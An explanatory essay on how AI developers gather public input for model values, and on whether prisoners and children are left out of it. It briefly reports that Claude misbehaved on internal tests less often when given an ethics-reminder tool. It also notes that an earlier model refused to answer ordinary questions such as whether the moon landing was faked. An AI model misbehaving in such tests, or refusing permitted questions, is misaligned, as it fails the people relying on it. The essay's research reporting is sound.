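# Including prisoners, children and other voiceless groups in AI value elicitation

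## What is AI value elicitation, and which groups go unheard in it?

AI value elicitation means asking people what an AI system should do or avoid, in a form that can guide the system's training or its written rules. A chatbot has to respond somehow to requests about politics, sex, medical risk and other subjects on which people disagree, and a rule written by a few employees then applies to every user. Since 2023, two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have therefore run public-input exercises, which collect views from people outside the company through surveys, votes, interviews or deliberation.

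Who takes part depends largely on who is easy to reach. A woman in Ohio who has joined a commercial survey panel may receive a link to vote on whether a chatbot should protect free speech even when the content could do harm. A man in a nearby state prison gets no link, and most prisons would not let him open one. The woman's twelve-year-old son may use the same chatbot for his homework, but the panel enrols only adults.

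AI affects both children and prisoners. According to UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), up to half of the children in its survey use AI, one in ten turn to it for advice about things that worry them, and children are over three times more likely to use it than their parents or caregivers. The survey reached about 1,000 children aged 12 to 17 in each of ten countries, all of whom already used the internet, so the figures don't cover children who are offline (UNICEF, 2026). Prisoners mostly encounter AI through prison authorities, which are adopting it for security, healthcare and management. Penal Reform International's *Global Prison Trends 2026* (2026) warns that this expansion has outpaced the safeguards. Prisoners and children are both voiceless groups, meaning people affected by a decision who lack a vote, a representative body or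 a place in the lists from which organisers draw participants.

### How a public answer reaches a model

In AI value elicitation, an organiser recruits people, usually by paying a survey company, and asks them questions. Staff then turn the answers into written principles, often with a language model's help. Finally, engineers train a model on those principles, or the company uses them to edit the rulebook that already guides the model's training.

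*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) collected values for training a model from 1,002 US adults, who submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on one another's. Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and off-topic statements, leaving 275. The researchers ranked these by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree, and worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution (the written principles it trained its models on). They merged overlapping statements and reworded the rest as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

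The rewording serves the training method, Constitutional AI. In outline, a model produces alternative responses to a prompt, a language model picks the one that better fits a given principle, and training on many such choices makes similar responses more likely. To find out whether the public's principles had any effect, Huang and colleagues trained a second model on Anthropic's own constitution and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two did equally well on language and mathematics. So public input can change what a model does, but the researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model follows any particular principle.

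OpenAI's counterpart to a constitution is the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave and was first published as a draft in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which participants ranked four possible responses to a prompt and explained their ranking, without reading the Model Spec. They also scored criteria for a good response from -10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. Where its rankings differed most from the participants', researchers or another model drafted changes to the text. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others and set the rest aside. It did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

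Recruitment is only the first stage where a view can be lost, though nobody can later restore a view that no participant expressed. Even if a prisoner got onto the panel, a moderator could delete his statement, too few other people could agree with it, or the company could judge it impractical.

### The main formats

A survey puts the same questions to everyone in a sample. If organisers draw the sample at random from a good list of the population, they can estimate how opinion divides across that population and how far off the estimate is likely to be. But respondents often answer questions about things they have never thought about, and their answers give little idea of what they would think after spending an afternoon on the subject.

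Online voting on statements lets participants write part of the questionnaire. On Polis, the best-known platform, each person votes "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add new ones for others to vote on. Software then groups people who vote alike, so that organisers can see which statements win support across the groups. The format is good at finding points the organisers had missed. For instance, participants in Huang and colleagues' exercise asked for responses suited to people with disabilities, a subject Anthropic's constitution did not specifically address. However, votes come without reasons, and participants never have to answer anyone who disagrees. If a group is missing, the exercise lacks both its votes and the statements it would have written.

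In an AI-led interview, a language model asks open questions by text or voice and follows up on the replies. This collects reasons in people's own words, from far more people than human interviewers could manage. But each person is still interviewed alone, and someone (or another model) has to summarize thousands of transcripts into a few themes. Rare views are the most likely to be lost in that step.

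The remaining two formats are mini-publics, small groups that organisers choose to resemble a population and that learn about an issue, discuss it and report a judgement. In a Deliberative Poll, members fill in a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups, question experts and then fill in the same questionnaire again. Some organisers add a control group that answers both times without deliberating, which helps to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news. The result estimates what the public would think under good conditions, and its accuracy depends on how well the sample represents the public. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont has pointed out that if deliberation changes opinions substantially, many people who did not take part will disagree with the result and will not feel that it represents them.

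A citizens' jury is smaller and longer. *Do consumer voices in health‐care citizens' juries matter?* (Krinks, Kendall and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual design as 12 to 24 citizens who meet for three to five days, question expert witnesses and, with a facilitator's help, reach a consensus or vote. They then report their recommendations to the relevant authority. A jury can show which arguments persuade people who have heard the evidence, but not how common a view is, and a different jury might well recommend something else.

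The practical differences between these formats matter as much as the theoretical ones for people who are hard to reach. Online surveys and votes require a device, an internet connection and usually the ability to read. A jury or a Deliberative Poll can be held in a prison classroom or a school hall and conducted almost entirely in speech, but it costs far more per person.

### Three ways of being voiceless

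People who cannot vote in public elections have little influence over the legislators who might regulate AI, and some mini-publics recruit from the electoral register, which may leave them out. Lacking a vote does not in itself exclude them from an AI company's survey, because companies don't need to consult the electoral roll. Nearly every US state takes the vote away from people serving a felony sentence, while people in jail awaiting trial generally keep it but often have no practical way to cast a ballot. Penal Reform International's *Global Prison Trends 2025* (2025) records both reforms of prisoners' voting rights and efforts to remove logistical barriers in the 2024 elections.

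Other groups are absent from the sampling frame, the list or panel from which organisers draw participants. Commercial panels consist of people who signed up online. Household surveys reach more people, but they commonly skip prisons, care homes and camps. Organisers may exclude these groups unintentionally, and the published results seldom show it, because a sample can match the adult population on age, sex, income and region without including anyone from an institution.

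Finally, infants and people not yet born cannot take part by speech or text at all. Many other people can take part only in certain formats. A person who cannot read can answer a spoken question, and a refugee who writes fluently in Arabic may fail an English-reading requirement like the one OpenAI set for its survey.

| Group | Vote in public elections | Place in the sampling frame | Speech or text |
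|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | Varies by country, and often by sentence | Missing from online panels and most household surveys | Both, though some read poorly |
| School-age children | None below voting age, usually 18 | Missing from adult panels; schools and parents can give access | Both, if the questions suit their age |
| People with dementia or intellectual disability | Usually, though some countries remove it from people under guardianship | Often missing, above all those in care homes | From full ability to none; many need support |
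| Refugees | Rarely in the host country | Often missing, above all those in camps | Both, in their own language |
| People who cannot read | Yes | Present in household surveys, mostly missing from online panels | Speech only |
| Infants | None | None | Neither |
| Future people | None | None | Neither |

The rows are approximate, and people can belong to more than one. Penal Reform International estimates that 259,000 children were in detention in 2024, and that another 19,000 live in prison with a parent or other caregiver who is serving time or awaiting trial.

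Sorting the groups this way is useful mainly because each obstacle needs a different remedy. To include prisoners or refugees, an organiser has to recruit outside the usual panel. People who cannot read, and many people with an intellectual disability, need the questions in another form. Infants and future people can only be included through a proxy, someone who speaks for them.

### How many people this concerns

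The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's *Prison Matters 2025* (2025) put the world's prison population at about 11.7 million at the end of 2023, or 145 for every 100,000 people. Penal Reform International was still using that total in May 2026. It covers everyone in prison, whatever their legal status, including some 3.7 million people, a little under a third, who were still waiting for a first decision in their case. The total is an estimate, and its gaps have political as well as statistical causes. An earlier count, the Institute for Crime & Justice Policy Research's *Prison populations continue to rise in many parts of the world* (2024), put the total at 10.99 million from published figures, and above 11.5 million only when it included estimates for detention centres in China and prison camps in North Korea.

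The United States confines nearly 2 million people on a given day (Sawyer, Nam-Sonenstein and Wagner, 2026, *Mass Incarceration*). Of these, 1.3 million are in state and federal prisons and 546,000 are in local jails (Prison Policy Initiative, 2026). Most of the others are in youth facilities, immigration detention or psychiatric confinement. The US rate is 580 people per 100,000 residents (Equal Justice Initiative, *U.S. Remains World Leader in Number of People Incarcerated*), four times UNODC's world rate, although the US figure includes more kinds of facility. A daily count understates how many people have been incarcerated at some point, since people enter US jails more than 7.6 million times a year, some of them repeatedly.

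Children outnumber prisoners by about 200 to one. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) tabulates United Nations estimates for 2024, which give 2,413 million people under 18 in a world population of 8,162 million, or close to 30 percent. Some 647 million of them are under five, and few of those could answer any question about an AI system. An adults-only rule removes all children from a sample that would otherwise mirror humanity. Prisoners would make up so little of that sample that their views would barely affect the results, even if every prison allowed access.

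### An objection to the word

Many people dislike the term "voiceless". The novelist Arundhati Roy argued in a 2004 lecture that no one is really voiceless, and that people called voiceless have been silenced or are people whom others would rather not hear. Prisoners file complaints and publish newspapers, and twelve-year-olds can say what they think. Penal Reform International describes a related campaign against dehumanising labels in criminal justice, often led by people who have been in prison. The objection to "voiceless" is largely right for every group in the table except infants and future people, to whom it doesn't apply. For the other groups, the word is defensible only as a description of how organisers recruit and listen.

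Some evidence suggests that people can be present at a deliberation and still go unheard. Krinks and colleagues reviewed research on patients and other service users in citizens' juries on health care. At a jury in Wales, a service user who appeared as a witness complained that she had received less time and lower standing than the professionals. Some facilitators in Australia told jurors to keep their own illnesses out of the discussion. A Canadian project had its jurors invent nine imaginary users of the health system instead of inviting real ones. In another jury, however, members made prominent recommendations based on service users' testimony, and Krinks and colleagues stress how little research there is on the question.

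These findings come from patients in health-care juries, so they are only a warning for AI. Participants in an online vote can't talk over one another, so any discounting of their views would have to happen elsewhere, most plausibly in moderation. Huang and colleagues' moderators rewrote unclear statements where they could, but removed those "too badly phrased to be understood". Such a rule is reasonable enough for a panel of practised survey-takers, but it would most affect people who left school early or are writing in a second language.

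## Whom have AI developers asked so far?

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI collected views from about 134,000 people, and neither company describes recruiting any of them through a prison, a school or a care home. In the 2023 exercise, a survey company, an age limit and two screening questions determined who could write statements before moderators reviewed any. In every exercise since, recruitment has also limited who could take part.

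### Public input that reached a rulebook

For the 2023 exercise, Huang and colleagues bought a sample from the survey company PureSpectrum that matched US adults on age, gender, income and geography. They could not match it on race because PureSpectrum's tools did not track race. Candidates answered two multiple-choice questions, one about what they had discussed with friends and family in the past month and one about what news they had read in the past four months. Only people who picked generative AI in both answers received an invitation.

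The researchers added this filter because their pilots attracted more spam without it. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT is much easier than both reading an article about it and talking about it at home, and people who had done both were probably more interested in technology than average. Huang and colleagues do not report how many candidates the filter excluded.

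Participants who were admitted had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one of their own. This rule reduced duplicates and nonsense, but it asks a lot of a slow reader. Together they cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Moderators then removed statements they judged irrelevant, including "The AI should report illegal activity", because a chatbot has no means of reporting anything. That reasoning is sound for a chatbot's constitution, but it would also have excluded much that a prisoner might want to say, since a statement about software that monitors phone calls or scores parole applications doesn't concern how a chatbot words its replies.

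About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. Anthropic's constitution included an instruction to prefer the response "most unobjectionable if shared with children", but none of the public's 75 principles mentions children. The researchers had also seeded the vote with 21 statements of their own, including one that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. That statement did not make the final text, presumably because one of the two opinion groups in the vote did not agree with it strongly enough.

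The model trained on the public's principles behaved a little differently from the one trained on Anthropic's constitution. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists accept that it happened, while the Anthropic model declined to answer. When asked whether to legalise murder, the public model argued against it, while the Anthropic model tended to refuse the topic. But the public model declined political opinion questions more often, and its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every US political group. Human raters noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless the two models were.

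Both were research models, but one principle from the online vote was later used in a commercial product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution, and it credited this exercise. Nobody can tell whether disabled people raised the concern, because Huang and colleagues chose not to break the input down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming that anyone "spoke for" a group.

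For its August 2025 survey, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants could explain their choices in their native language but had to read English. People in Kenya or India who read English well enough to compare four chatbot answers tend to have years of schooling and often higher incomes, so the requirement selected by class as well as by language. OpenAI acknowledges that the requirement biased the sample.

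The survey's main result was that participants agreed about 80 percent of the time with GPT-5 Thinking, the model that applied the Model Spec for the comparison. That model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect its earlier training rather than the Spec's text. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

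Those gaps led to the proposed changes. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, lists one adopted change, a modest one. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content"; the new wording allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, party or politician, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them. OpenAI rejected a more popular idea, allowing political content tailored to narrower audiences, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share of participants also wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had no objection in principle but deferred the change until it had done more work on safeguards. The website LLMBase gives the same account.

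The erotica proposal shows what can go wrong when a group is missing. Participants judged each response in isolation and so, in OpenAI's own example, assessed erotica without considering children's safety. The company's staff had to consider it afterwards, in a private review. They may well have reached the right answer, but teenagers know things about getting round an age check that neither the participants nor the reviewers are likely to know.

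OpenAI warns that it is less likely to adopt a public proposal for the Model Spec the higher up the hierarchy of instructions the proposal reaches. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places the special principles for users under 18 with the hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override. The rules for minors are therefore among those the public has the least chance of changing. The same post gives these principles as an example of an update prompted by new capabilities and products.

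### What became of the participants' own criteria

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the criteria for a good response that participants in OpenAI's survey had scored and, in part, written. Language models first removed entries they classed as unclear, contradictory or off the point, such as "+1" and "I like this", leaving about 15,000 criteria across 986 prompts. The full version of the dataset keeps all of these, including conflicts and spelling mistakes. A shorter core version keeps at most four per prompt, selecting the highest-rated ones that are compatible with one another. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives in the pool.

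An unusual criterion is at a disadvantage in either version because participants never saw what others had written, so only its author rated it. The size of the disadvantage depends on the scoring rule. The full version multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with 16 raters thus counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single rater (the fourth root of 16 is 2), where simple addition would make it count 16 times as much. A prisoner's lone objection would therefore keep much of its weight in the full version, but would be far less likely to survive the cut to four.

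Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores' predictions by having 982 people rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Of these participants, 685 had taken part before and 297, from 31 countries, were new. People preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60 percent of individual comparisons, against 50 percent by chance, and the scores matched about three quarters of the comparisons in the crowd's averaged ranking. The scores therefore describe the average participant better than they describe individuals, which is a drawback for anyone interested in people who are not average.

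One prompt in the dataset comes from a parent who wants help talking to a child "about our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the model should stay non-judgmental, affirm same-sex relationships, offer conversation starters with a short script, and encourage the parent to express unconditional love. These suggestions are considerate, but they are all based on the parent's request, and a twelve-year-old in that conversation might have added or removed some.

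OpenAI used the scores to compare existing GPT-5 models. Hitzig and colleagues regard CoVal primarily as a diagnostic and research tool, so there is no sign yet that it has changed how a model behaves. The researchers invite others to use the method with "populations that matter to them". Participants could do the same ranking and scoring on paper, in a classroom or a prison library.

### The October 2026 Model Spec

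It is harder to tell whether public input shaped the current Model Spec. When OpenAI released the February 2025 version, it said that it wanted "much more broad public input" in future and had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. By March 2026, OpenAI credited public feedback with many changes since the first version and listed "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs" among the sources of that feedback. Employees still write the text. Dozens have contributed passages, anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the result.

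On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations that their instructions do not address. It is unclear whether the 2025 survey, CoVal or any newer exercise influenced the rewrite. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and developers and users direct the models within them. People who are neither developers nor users have no role in that arrangement, although the value of care requires models to attend to the circumstances of those affected.

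The revision also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. That may make public input like CoVal's harder to use, because participants mostly wrote specific requests about specific answers. For example, a request for three conversation starters and a short script doesn't clearly fit in a document about five values, so someone at OpenAI would have to decide which value it expresses.

### Larger samples, looser ties to the model

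*What 81,000 people want from AI* describes Anthropic's biggest exercise. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. At the time, Anthropic required its users to be at least 18.

This open invitation reached some people whom surveys tend to miss. The published quotations include one from a person living in a US homeless shelter and one from a Ukrainian who cannot speak and had built a text-to-speech program with Claude's help. But both had found Claude on their own before they were asked for their opinion. Only about 2,000 interviews, or 2.5 percent, came from sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly 15 percent of the world's people.

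The other large exercise tried to reach people who do not use AI. For the first wave of its Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) hired the polling company YouGov, which questioned 51,993 members of its own online panel in November and December 2025. YouGov drew separate samples in every US state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, with quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. Respondents had to be at least 16, and this is the only one of these exercises with a stated minimum age below 18.

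Its results show roughly what an organiser misses by asking only users. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54 percent worried about job losses, compared with 70 percent of those who did not use it at all. Similarly, 46 percent of daily users at work feared that people will stop thinking for themselves, compared with 62 percent of those who never used it there. Using AI may calm people, or calmer people may be quicker to try it. Either way, a survey of account holders will understate these worries, and prisoners without internet access are among the people least likely to be daily users.

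Survey respondents and Claude's users also had different hopes for AI. When Americans in the survey chose their top three from a list, 48 percent picked curing diseases and 36 percent picked helping people with disabilities. Among Claude's users, the most common hope was to do better at their jobs, at 19 percent, while only 9 percent put solving society's problems first. Part of this gap comes from the question, because the interviewer asked what AI would do "for you" if the user could wave a magic wand. Still, a company that had only the interviews would get a picture of the public's hopes that leans toward work.

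The interviews and the survey are value elicitation only in a loose sense, because neither asked people to write or rank rules for a model. Anthropic used the interviews to plan a study of Claude's effects on users' wellbeing, and it treats the most common concerns as signals for further research. It links the survey to its proposals on regulation and the economy. It has not attributed any change in Claude's behaviour to either exercise.

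The best-documented effect of consultation on a model's behaviour since 2023 came from a conversation with a few scholars. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In one session, on neuroscience and character, the participants kept returning to the way a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task to receive a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to call it just before consequential actions, and it misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests. The researchers do not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. Anthropic hopes the talks will also inform Claude's constitution. It does not say how it chose the groups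 or how many people attended.

To be consulted in this way, people have to belong to an organised tradition with recognised thinkers. Anthropic lists legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions as the next participants. A child or a prisoner could enter such a discussion only as a topic that someone else raises.

Two other programmes have put more weight on ordinary people and on discussion. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Community Forum on generative AI, a Deliberative Poll in which about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met by video. They later took the format to other countries, and in 2025 the Stanford lab announced a forum on AI agents with several companies. The Collective Intelligence Project, the non-profit that ran the 2023 exercise with Anthropic, has since 2024 held Global Dialogues, recurring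 online consultations, each with around 1,000 people from dozens of countries. Forums that brief their members first do not need to screen out people who know nothing about AI, which helps people with little access to news. But both programmes run online, and their influence on any particular model is hard to trace.

The table compares the exercises by Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Exercise | Sampling frame | Minimum age | Language | Access needed | People | Effect on a model |
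|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | Commercial US panel, screened for familiarity with generative AI | 18 | English | Internet, reading, typing | 1,002 | Trained a research model; one principle later joined Claude's constitution |
| OpenAI's survey (2025) and CoVal | Recruits in 19 countries | Unclear | English for reading, own language for writing | Internet, fluent reading | About 1,000, plus 297 in CoVal's follow-up | Some changes to the Model Spec; CoVal only compares models |
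| Claude interviews (2025) | Everyone with a Claude.ai account | 18 | 70 languages used | Internet, an account | 80,508 | None specified |
| Public Record (2025) | YouGov's online US panel | 16 | Not stated | Internet | 51,993 | None specified |
| Talks with religious and philosophical traditions | Invitation by Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | Standing in a tradition or field | Not stated; over 15 groups | A reminder tool, in experiments |

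### Where each group drops out

Age limits exclude children before any question of access comes up. Organisers do this deliberately and for a respectable reason, since involving a minor usually means involving a parent. The choice of limit is harder to defend. Anthropic's two exercises of late 2025 overlapped but set different limits, 18 for the interviews and 16 for the survey, so a seventeen-year-old could share her fears about AI in YouGov's survey but not in the interviews with Claude.

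Prisoners drop out at the sampling frame, though nobody seems to have decided to exclude them. A man who joined a survey panel before his arrest stops answering its emails, and to the company he looks like any member who has lost interest. Even if he had received the 2023 invitation, the screening questions might well have excluded him, because they covered recent news and recent conversations with friends and family, and prisons restrict both.

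Statistical weighting can then hide the gap. Anthropic describes the Public Record as a survey of people who use the internet, but weights the answers to represent all US residents aged 16 and over. The Census Bureau counts people in prisons and nursing homes as residents, so the answers of people of the same age, sex, education and race outside these institutions stand in for theirs. This can misrepresent prisoners' views where imprisonment affects opinion, as it very likely does on questions about surveillance or trust in authority.

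Care home residents are left out at the same stage as prisoners, and people who cannot read are left out when they have to use a questionnaire or chat window. For refugees, the obstacle depends on the exercise. The interviews were open to anyone with an account, in dozens of languages, so a refugee who did not meet OpenAI's requirement to read English could still have taken part in them.

Organisers repeated some exclusions that they already knew about. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reviews ten teams that the company had funded to test ways of consulting the public about AI. Most had serious difficulty recruiting people with limited access to digital technology. Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that more optimistic participants were more supportive of how the models behaved. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation,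 held some of its discussions in person, but speech-recognition software transcribed Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon poorly. OpenAI published these findings 19 months before its own survey. That survey let participants write in their own language, which was an improvement, but OpenAI required them to read English despite knowing about these problems, probably because of cost.

The distinction matters because people can see a written rule and repeal it. OpenAI could translate its prompts, and Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching and more time for communities that have had little contact with generative AI. No written rule excludes prisoners, so somebody has to notice that they are missing, ask a prison for permission and pay for the visit. Huang and colleagues, OpenAI, and Hitzig and colleagues all list the limits of their samples. The characteristics they considered include age,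 income, education and geography, but none of the three mentions prisons or any other institution.

The Public Record's published results include breakdowns by party, education and use of AI but none for minors, a gap that would be easier to fill. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds make up about 3 percent of Americans aged 16 and over, so if YouGov's panel included them in proportion, about 1,600 of them answered, enough to estimate their opinions to within about 2.5 percentage points. Anthropic also does not state whether respondents could answer in Spanish, the main language of Puerto Rico.

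## Should prisoners and children have a say in an AI system's values?

Prisoners and children are missing from value elicitation exercises mainly because of how companies recruit. A company could argue that little is lost, since ten-year-olds don't vote anywhere and many countries take the vote away from people in prison. That argument has some force, but it depends on treating an opinion as a vote and on assuming that somebody has already settled whose views count.

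### Deciding who counts

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains that anyone designing a scheme for averaging human values must decide whose values to include (standing), how to find out what those people value (measurement) and how to combine the answers (aggregation). The designers must make these decisions at the start, because participants can't decide who takes part until someone has chosen them. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

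Baum gives the example of a driverless car that learns how to drive from its passengers. Passengers tend to want speed, while everyone else would benefit if the car used less energy. One study he cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 percent with the car's programming. A car that learns only from passengers gives no standing to the people outside it. A chatbot developer that interviews only its account holders makes the same choice, perhaps without realizing it. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods often combine many people's values implicitly.

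Seth Baum concludes that all this weakens the case for consulting society, since designers cannot escape ethical choices by handing them to the public. That is a fair warning to a company that hopes a survey will relieve it of responsibility. But a company that does consult the public has to defend its choice of whom to ask, and the fact that those people were on a panel it bought is a poor defence.

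### Being affected, and forfeiting a say

The simplest argument for including both groups is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The only other premise is that the values of AI systems affect prisoners and children, which is hard to deny for children who ask chatbots about their worries.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that organisers applying this affected-interests principle cannot first identify the affected people and then invite them, because who is affected depends on the decision, and the decision depends on who takes part. His solution was to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. He accepted that this comes close to giving everyone in the world a vote on everything.

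Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that each person's power should be proportional to what they have at stake. Under this principle, a prisoner without internet access has almost no claim to shape how a chatbot explains the moon landing, but a far bigger claim than most people to shape software that scores parole applications. A twelve-year-old who uses a chatbot every day has a considerable claim on how it talks to children. The principle therefore supports hearing both groups on a wide range of questions, but giving them equal weight only where their stakes equal other people's.

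Many people would say that prisoners have forfeited their political voice. Citizens obey laws on the understanding that others will too, and someone who commits a serious crime has benefited from others' obedience while breaking the law himself. It seems fair to suspend his say in making common rules until he has served his sentence. The victim of a violent robbery might also reasonably resent a company that sought the robber's opinion on how its product should behave.

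Courts have responded to this argument in different ways. In *Richardson v. Ramirez* (1974), three Californians who had completed their sentences and parole sued to regain the vote, and the US Supreme Court ruled against them. The Fourteenth Amendment reduces a state's seats in Congress if it denies men the vote, except for "participation in rebellion, or other crime", and the Court read that exception as permission to disenfranchise people with convictions. In *Hirst v United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005), a man serving a life sentence for manslaughter challenged Britain's ban on voting by convicted prisoners. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may use such a ban to prevent crime and encourage civic responsibility. But it found the British ban unlawful because it applied automatically to every convicted prisoner, whatever the offence or the length of the sentence. In 2012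 the same court upheld an Italian ban that took both into account.

American law allows people convicted of crimes to lose the vote even after their sentence ends, and European law allows this when the ban is selective. Both rules concern elections, where officials must count every valid ballot. A company that asks prisoners for advice can still reject it, as OpenAI rejected a popular proposal on political content. Nothing in either judgment suggests that a conviction removes a person's right to hold an opinion or complain to the authorities. A private company also should not add a penalty that no court imposed.

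Forfeiture also applies to fewer people than it seems to. Nearly one in three prisoners are still awaiting trial and have forfeited nothing. And if police and courts discriminate, excluding people with convictions brings that discrimination into the sample. Hames-García, in *Incarceration, reentry, and democracy*, describes a long case in Washington State in which a federal court found racial discrimination in the criminal justice system but still upheld the voting ban. Even in election law, forfeiture is usually temporary. Only three states now permanently disenfranchise people with felony convictions, and 23 restore the vote automatically on release.

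### A fair process, and people with harmful values

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues for inclusion in a different way in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Even if a machine learned ethics from examples of human behaviour, an engineer would still have to choose whose behaviour to use and which of it counts as good. Discovering the true moral theory would not be enough either. Reasonable people disagree about how to live, and no evidence would persuade them all, so a company that built the true theory into a powerful technology would be imposing it on everyone else. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find principles that people can accept as fair despite their disagreements.

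Gabriel considers three ways to choose principles for AI. Designers could build on human rights, which have support in many cultures and protect prisoners and children even if designers don't consult them. They could imagine people choosing rules from behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone who might turn out to be a prisoner or a child has reason to insist on decent treatment for both. Or designers could let people discuss and vote on the principles. Gabriel thinks this gives the result a legitimacy that the other methods don't, because people have actually endorsed it, but he leaves open who should take part.

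His description of an ideal process partly answers the question. The process would not favour any party arbitrarily, and it would consider the reasoned opinions of "all who are willing to cooperate in this venture". A prisoner or a fourteen-year-old who is willing to discuss the rules in good faith meets that condition. But the condition covers only whose reasons people consider, not how many votes each person gets.

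It also leaves room to exclude people who will not cooperate, and this argument against including prisoners is harder to answer than the argument that they have forfeited their say. Suppose a company asks whether a chatbot should help someone find a former partner's new address. A man convicted of stalking may have a strong interest in the chatbot helping, even though it shouldn't. Gabriel himself asks whether the data used to teach an AI its values should leave out people who are "manifestly unethical", but does not settle the question. Seth Baum notes that one could exclude serial killers and rapists as unfit, much as some democracies bar felons from voting, and that including enough people with vicious preferences could ruin the result.

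A criminal record is a crude test of someone's values. Prisons hold people convicted of drug possession or unpaid fines as well as murderers, and many stalkers have never been caught and may already sit on survey panels. Baum adds that ideas about who is mad or antisocial have changed greatly over time. A law-abiding majority can also hold harmful values. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that popularity does not make a discriminatory policy just, and treats people's preferences as evidence about what an AI should do, but not as decisive. If that is right, organisers need some check on harmful proposals, whoever makes them, and once they have one, they gain little by screening out prisoners in advance.

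### Extrapolated volition

The best-known scheme for giving an AI humanity's values deliberately included everyone. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A vastly capable AI would work out what each living person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the person they wished to be, then act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky offered this as a goal and did not claim to know how to build it.

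He dealt with hostile values mainly by having the AI work out what people would want if they understood themselves better. In his example, Fred decides to murder Steve and gives a high-minded reason, but his real motive is hatred, which Fred believes is never a good reason to kill. If Fred understood his motives, he would be horrified, so the AI would not count the murder among the things he wants. The method of combining people's wishes gave some further protection, because a strong, settled preference of 10 percent of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60 percent, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about.

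Yudkowsky admitted that this might not be enough. If 80 percent of people remained selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He refused to prevent this with a built-in bill of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality. He would want terrorists building such an AI to include the whole world, so he decided that he should do the same. The safeguard he allowed was a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the outcome and switch the system off.

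Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* proposes a filter in case a majority of people turn out to be selfish. The people who contributed to the project would get a single yes-or-no vote on the result, based on their own extrapolated wishes. If they rejected it, the AI would start again from all living humans but discard any decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. The filter depends on how a person would treat others, not on whether they have a criminal record.

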